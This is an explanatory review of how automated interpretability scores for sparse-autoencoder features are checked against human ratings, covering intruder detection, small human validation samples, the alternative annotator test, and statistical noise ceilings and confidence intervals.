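Much of this noise disappears when Karvonen and colleagues average over 1,000 features to compare autoencoders. It matters more for individual features, where it probably brings the correlation with human grades below 0.59. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that automated scores may miss insights that researchers gain from examining features by hand.

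### A task with a correct answer

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can describe it briefly in words. They consider a feature interpretable if a person understands it intuitively and can therefore tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. They treat human judgement as the gold standard and accept language models as evaluators only if the models' judgements correlate strongly with people's.

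They tested this with intruder detection, adapted from a 2009 test in which people looked for the word that didn't belong to a topic. Each question works as follows:

1. A program picks a feature and one of ten activation deciles. Each decile contains a tenth of the feature's activations, ordered by strength.
2. It takes four texts from this decile and marks the tokens that activate the feature.
3. It adds an intruder, a text that activates other features but not this one, and marks random tokens in it. Their number is the average number of marked tokens in the other four texts, rounded down.
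4. The evaluator sees the five texts, each 32 tokens long, and picks the intruder.

The intruder text has marked tokens too, because an evaluator could otherwise find it immediately. The evaluator has to notice that these tokens don't fit the pattern in the other texts. A feature's score is the percentage of questions the evaluator answers correctly, and guessing gives 20%.

The features came from four autoencoders, one for each of layers 9, 15, 21 and 27 of SmolLM2 135M, a small public language model. Each autoencoder allowed 32 active features per token. Paulo and Belrose were the human evaluators for 56 features, about 14 per layer. They mixed the features so that they rarely got two questions in a row about the same one, and they didn't know which decile the texts came from.

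Using authors as evaluators is less of a problem here than in Jermyn's rating, where a more generous standard could have raised a unit's score. In intruder detection, an author who hopes features are interpretable still has to pick the right text. But the authors' experience with features may have helped them, so people without it might score lower.

### How people and models scored

People found the intruder in 65% of the questions on average, and in 78% when the texts came from the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. If a person either knows the answer or guesses at random, the average accuracy $a$ depends on the share of questions $s$ to which they know the answer:

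$$a = s + \frac{1-s}{5}$$

An accuracy of 65% then means that people knew the answer to about 56% of the questions. In the highest deciles, they knew about 73%. These figures are rough estimates because, in practice, people can also rule out one or two texts and guess among the rest.

The scores of individual features are less certain. People answered 10 to 20 questions for most features, and as few as eight for some. With 15 questions and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. Someone who guessed every time would get at least five of 15 right about one time in six, so a few features that scored above 30% may not be interpretable.

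The Spearman correlation between the human scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.85. Paulo and Belrose also report Pearson correlations for five models, which each answered 100 questions per feature:

| Model | Correlation with the human scores | Correlation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | – |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
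| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of only 27%, so it was guessing much of the time, yet its scores still correlated moderately with the human scores. This is possible because a model that fails most questions can still do better on the features that people find clear.

The four stronger models agree more closely with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than any of them does with people. This may be because the human scores are noisier, since they come from far fewer questions, or because the models make similar mistakes. If the models do make similar mistakes, adding more models to the comparison would not bring the automated score closer to human scores.

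### Why the same task makes the comparison clearer

Jermyn and Claude scored units using different information and different scales. A difference between their scores could have many causes, so it would not show which of the two was stricter.

In intruder detection, people and models see texts chosen in the same way, give the same kind of answer and are equally likely to be right if they guess at random. Any difference between their scores for a feature must therefore come from the evaluators themselves or from which questions they happened to get. Because the scores are on the same scale, researchers can also see whether people or models score higher overall.

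Paulo and Belrose also compared the human intruder scores with other automated scores for the same 56 features. The correlation was 0.84 for Claude's intruder score, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. This suggests that giving people and the model the same task matters, because the features and the human scores were identical in all three comparisons. The 0.50 is also a second estimate of how well a detection score of the kind SAEBench uses matches human judgments, and it is close to the 0.59 from the human grades.

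Removing the explanation wasn't enough by itself to produce close agreement. Paulo and Belrose tried a cheaper test, example embedding scoring, in which a small model with 22 million parameters turns each text into a vector. For an activating text with vector $\mathbf{q}$, they calculated

$$\Delta = \text{average similarity of } \mathbf{q} \text{ to activating texts} - \text{average similarity of } \mathbf{q} \text{ to other texts}$$

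They did the same for non-activating texts with the two groups swapped. If a feature responds to one recognisable kind of text, its activating texts should be more similar to each other than to non-activating ones. This test uses no explanation either, but its correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose think the small model mostly responded to the whole text rather than to the marked tokens.

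Detection has a similar limitation because its texts have no marked tokens. Fuzzing and intruder detection, the two tests that mark tokens for the language model, correlated most strongly with the human scores. Automated tests may therefore need to show the evaluator where the feature is active, as the displays for human raters do.

### What intruder detection does not measure

A person can find the intruder without understanding the feature correctly. One example is the feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If four texts have "stop" marked and the fifth has random words marked, anyone can pick out the fifth, even if they believe that the feature responds to every "stop". Intruders come from texts that activate other features, and most are not near misses. A stricter test could use an intruder in which "stop" appears without "don't" or "won't".

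Single-token features, which were common in Anthropic's shuffled model, should also be very easy for both people and models in this test, so the two could agree closely even if many of the features were this simple. Paulo and Belrose did not test features from a random model. They also did not test neurons, so their results can't be used to estimate how much clearer features are than neurons.

Because all four activating texts come from the same decile, a feature could get a high score in every decile even if it responds to one topic when strongly active and another when weakly active. Paulo and Belrose tested for this with a variant in which all five texts activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. If the feature means the same thing at every strength, an evaluator should do no better than chance at picking out that text.

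Llama 3.1 70B picked the right text in 51% of the questions when four texts came from the highest decile and one from the lowest. When the four came from low deciles, its accuracy was no better than chance, and it fell below chance, to around 13%, if the fifth came from a high decile. Perhaps the strong example looked like the clearest instance of the pattern, so the model picked a weak one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. No person did this variant, so it is unclear whether people would notice the change in meaning.

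In the ordinary test, accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile of activation strength than in the bottom one. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even in the low deciles. This suggests that weak activations carry some information, at least when the evaluator compares them with others of similar strength.

### Agreement between the two people

Paulo and Belrose checked how well two people agreed on a separate set of 40 features, with only three to five questions per feature. The correlation between the two people was 0.87, which would imply a fairly high noise ceiling for this task. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one person and 0.69 with the other.

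A correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high when each score comes from only four questions, because one lucky guess changes a score by 25 points. If the true accuracies were spread evenly between 20% and 100%, and two equally skilled people each answered a different set of four questions per feature, chance alone would limit the expected correlation to about 0.53. The two people therefore probably answered the same questions, though the paper doesn't say so. If they did, some of the agreement comes from questions that were easy or hard for both, and the correlation doesn't show that either person's score would stay the same with new questions about the same feature.

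The difference between 0.86 and 0.69 suggests that Claude's apparent agreement with people depends on who the person is, but it may be due to chance. With 40 features, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.75 to 0.92 and 0.48 to 0.82. A study with only the second person would have made Claude look like a noticeably worse substitute for people.

### Why people scored higher than models

People mostly scored features higher than the models did. Paulo and Belrose call this good news because it suggests that models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. If they were, some features would score high with models and low with people, and an autoencoder could get a good automated score even though its features made no sense to anyone.

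The result is reassuring about such features, but a model could miss obvious patterns on many features and still use patterns that people can't see on a few. The scores for individual features are more informative here than the averages, and the best ones to check would be those for features on which the model did better than people. With 10 to 20 human answers per feature, however, the model would do better on some features by chance.

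People also had an advantage because they saw the same feature 10 to 20 times and could remember its pattern, while the models answered each question in a new conversation. Paulo and Belrose mixed the questions to reduce this effect, but a memorable feature would still become easier over time. Comparing people's first answer for each feature with their later ones would show how much they learned. If the gap came mainly from memory, the models might be as good as people at recognising a new pattern.

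The gap between human and model scores matters little for ranking features but more for counting the interpretable ones. If a researcher calls a feature interpretable when it scores above 60%, a model that scores lower than people will find fewer interpretable features than people would. The size of this error depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would reject almost every feature. A model stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet might match or exceed people's scores, and researchers would then have to check again whether it was relying on patterns that people can't see.

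## Small human checks used to justify language-model judges

In several recent papers, a language model scores the features, and people check only a small sample to show that its scores are reasonable. The strength of this evidence depends on what the people judged, how much the sampled features varied, and how well the people agreed.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score features from RouteSAE, an autoencoder that selects which layer of the language model to read for each token. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a training penalty that discourages an autoencoder from spreading one concept over several features, and used GPT-5-mini to check that the features stayed interpretable. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an agent, a language model that plans and runs its own experiments,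 to describe features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) had people check texts that a model had written rather than scores it had given. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) compared two language models' scores with each other.

| Study | Sample | Raters | Blinding | Main result | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 100 features | People, number not reported | Not reported | Similar category totals; most scores less than 2 points apart | Not reported |
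| Tian and colleagues | 102 texts | People, including at least one author | Origin of each text hidden | 79% of generated texts "indistinguishable", 83% of real ones | Not reported |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 features, 450 predictions per person | Three paid annotators from a university | Not reported | 97.3% match; Pearson 0.74 | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 features | Two researchers who know autoencoders | Model's scores and each other's ratings hidden | Spearman 0.809 and 0.777 | Spearman 0.865; 70% on relation labels |
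| Mendoza-Smith | 25 features per autoencoder type | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o | Autoencoder type hidden | Spearman 0.74 between the two models | – |

None of these samples includes neurons. In their instructions, Jin and colleagues told the annotators that they were studying "neurons", but all 30 units were autoencoder features.

### When only the totals match

GPT-4o received the tokens that activate a RouteSAE feature, with their context, and classified the feature as low-level (responding to particular words), high-level (responding to longer patterns) or undiscernible (seemingly noise). It also scored each feature from 1 to 5 for consistency, on nearly the same scale as in Anthropic's 2024 comparison of autoencoders. People then received the same material for 100 random features.

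Shi and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o assigned almost the same percentage of features to each category. They call this strong agreement, but the percentages could match even if people and GPT-4o disagreed about many individual features. Suppose that people call 60 features low-level, 30 high-level and 10 undiscernible. A model that handed out the same numbers of labels at random would match these totals perfectly, but it would agree with people on only about 46 of the 100 features. (These numbers are invented.)

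The score comparison has a similar problem. GPT-4o's score was less than two points from the human score for most features. But GPT-4o's average score for RouteSAE features was above 4.4, so most of its scores must have been 4 or 5. If the human scores were similarly high, a model that gave every feature a 4 would nearly always be within one point of them without distinguishing clear features from unclear ones. A correlation or a table of paired scores would have shown whether GPT-4o made this distinction, without any more rating.

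One of the paper's examples suggests that GPT-4o's judgments could be too generous. GPT-4o described a feature as responding to words such as "each", "neither" and "both", and found no exceptions. In the three examples the paper prints, the highlighted words are "next", "on" and "onto", all in sentences about moving on to something new. The other examples may fit better, but a person who saw only these three would probably describe the feature differently.

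The paper uses GPT-4o's scores to rank RouteSAE above other autoencoders, but people scored only RouteSAE's features. If GPT-4o was too strict with features from the other autoencoders, the human scores would not show it. Having people score 50 features from RouteSAE and 50 from a competitor would have tested the ranking better.

### A 97.3% match and a correlation of 0.74

For each of 30 features, Jin and colleagues had an annotator read 15 activating texts, write an explanation, and use it to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. GPT-5-mini made predictions for the same new texts, using an explanation written by a language model. On average, an annotator's predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74.

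A high match is easy to get if nearly all the correct answers are "inactive". Jin and colleagues don't report the share of positive answers, but they print one full set of texts, for a feature that responds to round shapes. About five of the 15 texts fit the explanation, not counting one that mentions the "eleventh round" of a sports series. If a third of the texts are typically positive, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 67% of the time, so the imbalance alone can't explain the 97.3% match.

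The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The match counts single predictions, while the correlation compares whole features, each scored by the share of its 15 predictions that were correct. For two sets of scores with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\sigma_d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two scores for a feature.

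If the person and the model agree on 97.3% of 450 predictions, they disagree on about 12, or 0.4 per feature. Exactly one of them is right each time they disagree, so the difference between their scores changes by one text. If the disagreements fall on features at random and each is equally likely to be the one who is right, the variance of that difference, $\sigma_d^2$, is about 0.4. The correlation between their scores is then 0.74 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.88 texts, or about 6 percentage points.

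A spread this small is plausible because GPT-5-mini's average score was about 92% for both autoencoder types in the sample. Most features would have had 13 to 15 correct predictions, so a single mismatch could change their order. If the sample had contained many unclear features and the standard deviation had been three texts, the same 12 mismatches would have given a correlation of 0.98.

The high match is still informative. If a person and GPT-5-mini each got 8% of the texts wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, their answers would match on only about 85% of the texts. A 97% match would mean they mostly made the same mistakes, perhaps on texts where the feature didn't follow its apparent pattern. Low scores would then usually reflect problems with the feature rather than errors by the judge. This assumes that people were about as accurate as GPT-5-mini, but Jin and colleagues don't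 report human accuracy.

They also don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators matched GPT-5-mini on 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of texts. If all three judged the same texts, any two of them must have agreed on at least 94.3%, because with only two possible answers, two annotators disagree only when exactly one of them differs from the model.

Agreement on the scores of whole features is less certain. The correlations between GPT-5-mini's scores and those of the three annotators were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. With only 30 features, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation is about 0.35 to 0.81. The check supports using GPT-5-mini to show that features remained broadly interpretable, but not to rank autoencoders whose scores are nearly equal. The average score was 92.4% with the new penalty and 92.1% without it, and it is not known whether human raters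 would have found the same difference.

### Two researchers who rated the same features

Liu and colleagues report the human agreement figures that the other studies in the table lack. Their agent describes what activates a feature, which tokens the feature makes more likely when amplified, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes these descriptions and also scores the connection from 1 to 5. The agent can revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds to reach a score of at least 4 and pass two other tests.

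Repeated revision could make the score less reliable, because the agent might find wording that scores well with DeepSeek without making sense to people. People therefore needed to judge the final descriptions rather than the first drafts. Liu and colleagues had two researchers do this, independently rating how plausible each connection was without seeing DeepSeek's scores.

| Comparison | Spearman correlation | Same pass or fail decision |
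|---|---|---|
| First researcher and DeepSeek | 0.809 | 95.0% |
| Second researcher and DeepSeek | 0.777 | 92.5% |
| The two researchers | 0.865 | 92.5% |

DeepSeek's scores correlated with each researcher's ratings almost as strongly as the two researchers' ratings correlated with each other. With only 40 features, the differences between these correlations could be due to chance. The researchers' ratings were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features, and their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.841. This measure counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement, which suits an ordered scale.

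The sample probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for typical features. Liu and colleagues chose features with low, middle and high scores, whereas 80% of the 250 features in their main experiment passed all three tests. A random sample would have contained fewer clear failures, so the raters would have had to make finer distinctions. Choosing features across the range is a sensible way to test whether DeepSeek can recognise bad descriptions, but the resulting correlations aren't comparable with the 0.74 from Jin and colleagues' sample, where most scores were probably high.

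The researchers agreed less when they had to name the type of connection. They labeled a feature's input and output "Equivalent" if both expressed the same concept, "Shift" if they expressed different but related concepts, and "Break" if there was no supported connection. They chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.576.

These two figures imply that chance agreement was about 29%. If two people use three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is at least 33%. The researchers must therefore have used the labels in different proportions, probably because they drew the boundaries between labels in different places.

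Someone else could reasonably give the same label to two features that Liu and colleagues label differently. They label one "Equivalent" because it responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone". They label the other "Shift" because it responds to legal citations and promotes words such as "statutes" and "enacted".

One of the paper's main findings is that 70.7% of 215 features have inputs and outputs that are not equivalent. A language model helped assign the labels behind this figure, and the authors reviewed them. DeepSeek's close agreement with people on plausibility doesn't make the figure reliable, because the figure depends on a different judgement, on which the two researchers agreed less often.

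### The alternative annotator test

A model doesn't have to agree perfectly with people to replace one of them as a rater. It could be enough for it to agree with the other raters about as well as that person does. The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed in 2025, turns this idea into a statistical test:

1. Leave out one person and keep the others as the reference.
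2. For each item, check whether the model's answer or the left-out person's answer matches the reference better. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Let $\rho_m$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_p$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Test whether $\rho_m > \rho_p - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance.
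4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) reportedly used this test in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, with three graduate students, 100 features and a tolerance of 0.15. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, receives a feature description and three sets of texts written by the studied model. The model wrote one set while the researchers amplified the described feature, and the other two while they amplified random features. The judge has to pick the set that fits the description, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

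The judge, GPT-4o mini, needs checking because a wrong choice has several possible causes. For features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, it picked the right set 49% of the time when the descriptions came from activating texts. The wrong choices may have come from poor descriptions, from amplifying a feature with no visible effect, or from the judge missing something a person would have noticed.

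In an invented example, suppose the left-out student matches the other two better on 16 of 100 features, the model does so on 12, and they tie on 72. Ties count for both, so $\rho_p$ is 0.88 and $\rho_m$ is 0.84. The model is 4 percentage points behind, with a standard error of about 5. It would fail if it had to beat the student, but the test only requires it to be significantly less than 15 points behind. It meets that requirement (p ≈ 0.02) before the correction for multiple tests.

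The tolerance accounts for a model being much cheaper than a person, but it also lets a judge pass while being slightly worse than every person in the sample. The test also becomes easy if the people hardly agree with each other, because even a model that guesses may match them as well as they match one another. A pass is much more convincing when the researchers also report how well the people agreed.

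### The study that includes neurons

Of these six groups, only Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested neurons as well as features. They used 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and thousands of autoencoder features from other models. They wanted to compare ways of writing descriptions, and their results don't show whether neurons or features are easier to understand.

In one test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. Descriptions based on activating texts passed for about 86% of the neurons. For the residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, only about 67% of descriptions passed, even when they also used information about the feature's effect on the output.

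The neurons and features come from different models, and the test is probably harder for features, so these results don't show that neurons are clearer. A sparse feature can be inactive on all ten sentences, and this tie counts as a failure. Exact ties are much less likely for a neuron, so even a useless description of one would pass about half the time. A fair comparison would need human judgements of both types from the same model.

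### What control texts can rule out

Anthropic's researchers had trouble measuring the sensitivity of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. Tian and colleagues found a way to measure a feature's sensitivity without a written description of the feature. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen excerpts that activate the feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

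A low score could mean that the feature misses relevant texts, or that GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts that weren't similar enough. To find out which, Tian and colleagues showed people several activating excerpts and one new text. The raters had to call the new text "indistinguishable", "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated", without knowing where it came from. The 102 texts were of three kinds:

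| Text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
| Real text that activated the feature (positive control) | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable", 96% at least "closely related" |
| Generated for a random other feature (negative control) | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Without the controls, the 79% would be hard to interpret, because raters who saw a resemblance everywhere could have produced it. Such raters would also have accepted some of the negative controls. The positive controls show how often raters call a text indistinguishable when it does activate the feature. That rate is a better standard than 100%, because even real examples can differ slightly.

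Raters accepted none of the 16 negative controls, but with so few controls, their true acceptance rate for such texts could plausibly be as high as about 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between real and generated texts runs from about 14 percentage points in favour of the generated texts to 22 in favour of the real ones.

The negative controls were also easy, since texts for a random other feature are usually about a different subject. Like most intruders in EleutherAI's test, they can't show whether raters would notice a text that almost matches the feature. Raters may have missed that some generated texts lacked a small detail.

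Tian and colleagues chose only features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 for this check. Of 1,347 such features in one large autoencoder, 82 activated on no more than half of their generated texts. The human ratings make it more likely that these 82 features miss relevant texts. The ratings support using GPT-4.1-mini to write test texts, but they don't show that it can judge interpretability.

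The researchers also looked at features with high sensitivity but low automated interpretability scores. Most seemed interpretable, and the researchers attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation. This inspection was informal and lacked the controls, but it suggests that human raters may find more errors by rating features on which two automated measures disagree than by rating a random sample of the same size.

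### Agreement between two models

Mendoza-Smith designed an autoencoder that saves storage by letting each feature's direction use only some of the dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of features from 1 to 5 without knowing which autoencoder they came from. The average was 3.72 for features that used 200 of 512 dimensions, 3.59 for a standard autoencoder and 2.83 for features that used only seven. The Spearman correlation between the two models' ratings was 0.74.

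This is the same as the average correlation between people and GPT-5-mini in Jin and colleagues' study, but agreement between two models is a different kind of evidence. Two models can agree because both rate features as people would, or because they share a bias. For example, both may recognise an obscure programming library that most people don't know, or give high ratings to any feature that responds to a single word.

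Suppose that a share $h$ of the variance in each model's ratings reflects human judgement, a share $c$ comes from biases that the models have in common, and the rest is each model's own error. If these parts are independent, then

$$r_{\text{model, model}} = h + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{model, people}} = \sqrt{h}$$

A correlation of 0.74 between the models determines only the sum of $h$ and $c$. If the models shared no bias, each model's correlation with an error-free human rating would be 0.86. That correlation would be 0.61 if shared bias accounted for half of the 0.74, and zero if it accounted for all of it.

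Agreement between models can still show whether a result depends on the choice of judge. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the ranking of the five autoencoder types did not change, and the correlations between the two models' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. But the two are closely related OpenAI models, so they are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol score the descriptions that DeepSeek had already scored. The Spearman correlation between the two models was 0.649, lower than DeepSeek's correlation with either researcher. These correlations don't show that DeepSeek agrees better with people than with another model, because they cover different sets of features. The models scored all 250 features, most of which had passed, while the researchers rated 40 chosen to include low, middle and high scores. A fair comparison would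 require calculating GPT-5.6-Sol's agreement with DeepSeek and with the researchers on those same 40 features.

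## How rater disagreement limits the validation of automated scores

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. To judge how good that is, researchers need the noise ceiling, which they can estimate from how well two people agree.

### The highest correlation a scorer can reach

Suppose that each feature has a true level of interpretability $T$, and that a person's rating is $X = T + E$, where the error $E$ is unrelated to $T$. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between features:

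$$\rho_X = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Nobody can observe $T$, but $\rho_X$ can be estimated if a second person rates the same features. If both people make errors of the same size and their errors are unrelated, their ratings have only $T$ in common, so the covariance of the ratings is $\sigma_T^2$. Dividing it by the variance of the ratings gives their correlation, which equals $\rho_X$. Jermyn was the only rater in 2023, so $\rho_X$ can't be estimated this way for his ratings.

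An automated score $Y$ has its own reliability $\rho_Y$. If its errors are unrelated to the person's, the observed correlation is

$$r_{XY} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that error-free versions of both measures would have. This is the attenuation formula. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$, apart from chance variation in the sample. The two people in EleutherAI's test had a correlation of 0.87, so a scorer without any noise could reach about $\sqrt{0.87} = 0.93$ against one of them.

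The ceiling of 0.93 probably doesn't apply to the sample that gave Claude's correlation of 0.85, so dividing 0.85 by 0.93 to get 0.91 isn't a sound way to estimate Claude's correlation with error-free human scores. The ceiling is based on a reliability of 0.87, which comes from 40 features with three to five questions each. The 0.85 comes from a different sample of 56 features, most with 10 to 20 questions each, and more questions mean less error. Reliability also depends on how much the features differ. If their true levels were only half as spread out and the rating errors stayed the same size, the reliability would fall from 0.87 to 0.63 and the ceiling from 0.93 to 0.79.

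The correction makes more sense when all the ratings cover the same features, as in Liu and colleagues' study. Their two researchers' ratings correlated at 0.865 with each other and at 0.793, on average, with DeepSeek's. Dividing 0.793 by $\sqrt{0.865}$ gives a correlation of about 0.85 between DeepSeek's ratings and error-free human ratings of those 40 features.

The formula also assumes unrelated errors, and EleutherAI's smaller sample gives a reason to doubt this. Claude's correlations with the two people were 0.86 and 0.69. If all three evaluators made unrelated errors, the reliability of the first person's scores would be

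$$\rho_1 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{1C}}{r_{2C}} = \frac{0.87 \times 0.86}{0.69} \approx 1.08$$

where $C$ stands for Claude. A reliability above 1 is impossible. Chance could explain it, since the result would be 0.94 if the lowest correlation were 0.80. But the two people probably answered the same questions. In that case their errors are related, and 0.87 is too high as an estimate of reliability. With the earlier estimate of 0.53 for two people who answer different questions, the ceiling would be only about 0.73.

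### What 40 features can show

A correlation from a small sample is imprecise. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, statisticians convert it to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features. Converting the two ends back gives the interval for $r$.

| Comparison | Features | Correlation | 95% interval |
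|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 40 | 0.87 | 0.77–0.93 |
| Claude and the second person | 40 | 0.69 | 0.48–0.82 |
| Claude and the human scores in the larger sample | 56 | 0.85 | 0.76–0.91 |

The interval for agreement between the two people corresponds to a ceiling between 0.88 and 0.96. Forty features are therefore enough to show that people agree far better than chance, but too few to show whether a scorer with a correlation of 0.85 is close to the ceiling or well below it. About 120 features would narrow the interval around 0.85 to 0.79–0.89.

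Claude probably agreed better with one person than with the other on these questions. Its correlations with the two people, 0.86 and 0.69, have overlapping intervals, but the overlap can make the difference look more like chance than it is. Both correlations use the same features and the same scores from Claude, so they share much of their sampling error. Williams's test accounts for this and gives $t \approx 4.1$ and a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is only approximate because a score based on three to five questions can take only a few values.

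### Averaging several raters

Averaging the ratings of several people cancels some of their errors. If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ equally good raters:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The table shows the effect when one rater's reliability is 0.6.

| Raters | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for a noise-free scorer |
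|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A model can therefore agree better with the average rating than two people agree with each other, even if it is no better than a person. Suppose the model's scores are as noisy as one person's ratings, with a reliability of 0.6. Their correlation with the average of three people's ratings is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.82}$, or 0.70, while the correlation between two people's ratings is 0.60. The model's correlation is higher because the average contains less error than any one person's ratings. To make the comparison fair, researchers can leave one person out and compare both that person and the model with the average of the other two. In this example, both correlations would be 0.67.

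Human scores can be very noisy even with 30 answers per item. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an automated score for image-recognition networks and compared it with existing human data on 767 units. For each question, people saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. A unit's human score is the share of correct answers from about 30 people. The automated score used the image-similarity model DreamSim to compare the new images with the examples.

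The automated and human scores had a correlation of 0.80, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling of 0.82. To estimate the ceiling, they treated each unit's observed human score as its true accuracy and simulated new answers at random, repeating this 1,000 times. According to the appendix, they then correlated the simulated answers with the automated score. That would normally give less than 0.80 because the simulation adds noise, so 0.82 is presumably the correlation between the simulated answers and the assumed true accuracies.

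This estimate of the ceiling is approximate. It treats all of the spread in the observed scores as real, but some of that spread is noise, which makes the ceiling too high. The simulation also ignores that some questions about a unit are probably easier than others, so it may add too much noise, which would make the ceiling too low. The automated score seems to be close to the limit that these data allow, but the exact gap of 0.02 is not reliable.

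Noise in the automated score also limits how strongly it can correlate with human ratings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated automated scoring with new random draws of activating examples and reported the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For Pythia-160M, it was 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation. At those values, the expected correlation with even error-free human ratings would be at most 0.59 for fuzzing and 0.42 for detection.

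Paulo and colleagues found higher correlations with human grades, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, so their scores must have been more reliable. If the errors of people and models were unrelated, the reliabilities were at least the squares of those correlations, about 0.48 and 0.35. The two papers used different models and scoring setups, so a reliability from one can't simply be applied to the other.

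Averaging also makes automated scores more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the Pythia fuzzing scores would have to be averaged over about six draws to reach a reliability of 0.75, and the detection scores over about 14. Averaging simulation scores would hardly help, because a single draw contains almost no stable information about which features are better.

### When the correlation comes from a gap between groups

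How much a mixed sample of features and neurons raises a correlation depends on the gap between the two groups. Suppose that half the units are features and half are neurons, and that features score $d$ standard deviations higher than neurons on both the human and the automated measure. If the correlation within each group is $r_w$, the correlation over the whole sample is

$$r = \frac{r_w + d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

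With a gap of two standard deviations, $d^2/4$ is 1, and the overall correlation is 0.5 even if the scores are unrelated to the human ratings within each group. The correlation is 0.69 with a gap of three standard deviations and 0.80 with a gap of four. It comes entirely from identifying which group a unit belongs to, which a scorer might do by counting how many tokens activate the unit.

The gap between the groups also raises the correlation between human raters. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.6 within each group, they correlate at 0.8 over a mixed sample with a gap of two standard deviations. A high ceiling from a mixed sample therefore doesn't show that people agree about which features are clearer than others.

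The vision study gives an example of how group averages can hide poor scores. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the results of three image-similarity models with human scores, for individual units and for averages over each network.

| Similarity model | Correlation of network averages | Correlation of individual units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.98 | About 0.5 |

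All three metrics look almost perfect when scores are averaged by network, across 14 experimental conditions. DreamSim is much better than LPIPS, but this is visible only at the level of individual units. Any of the three might be good enough for comparing whole networks.

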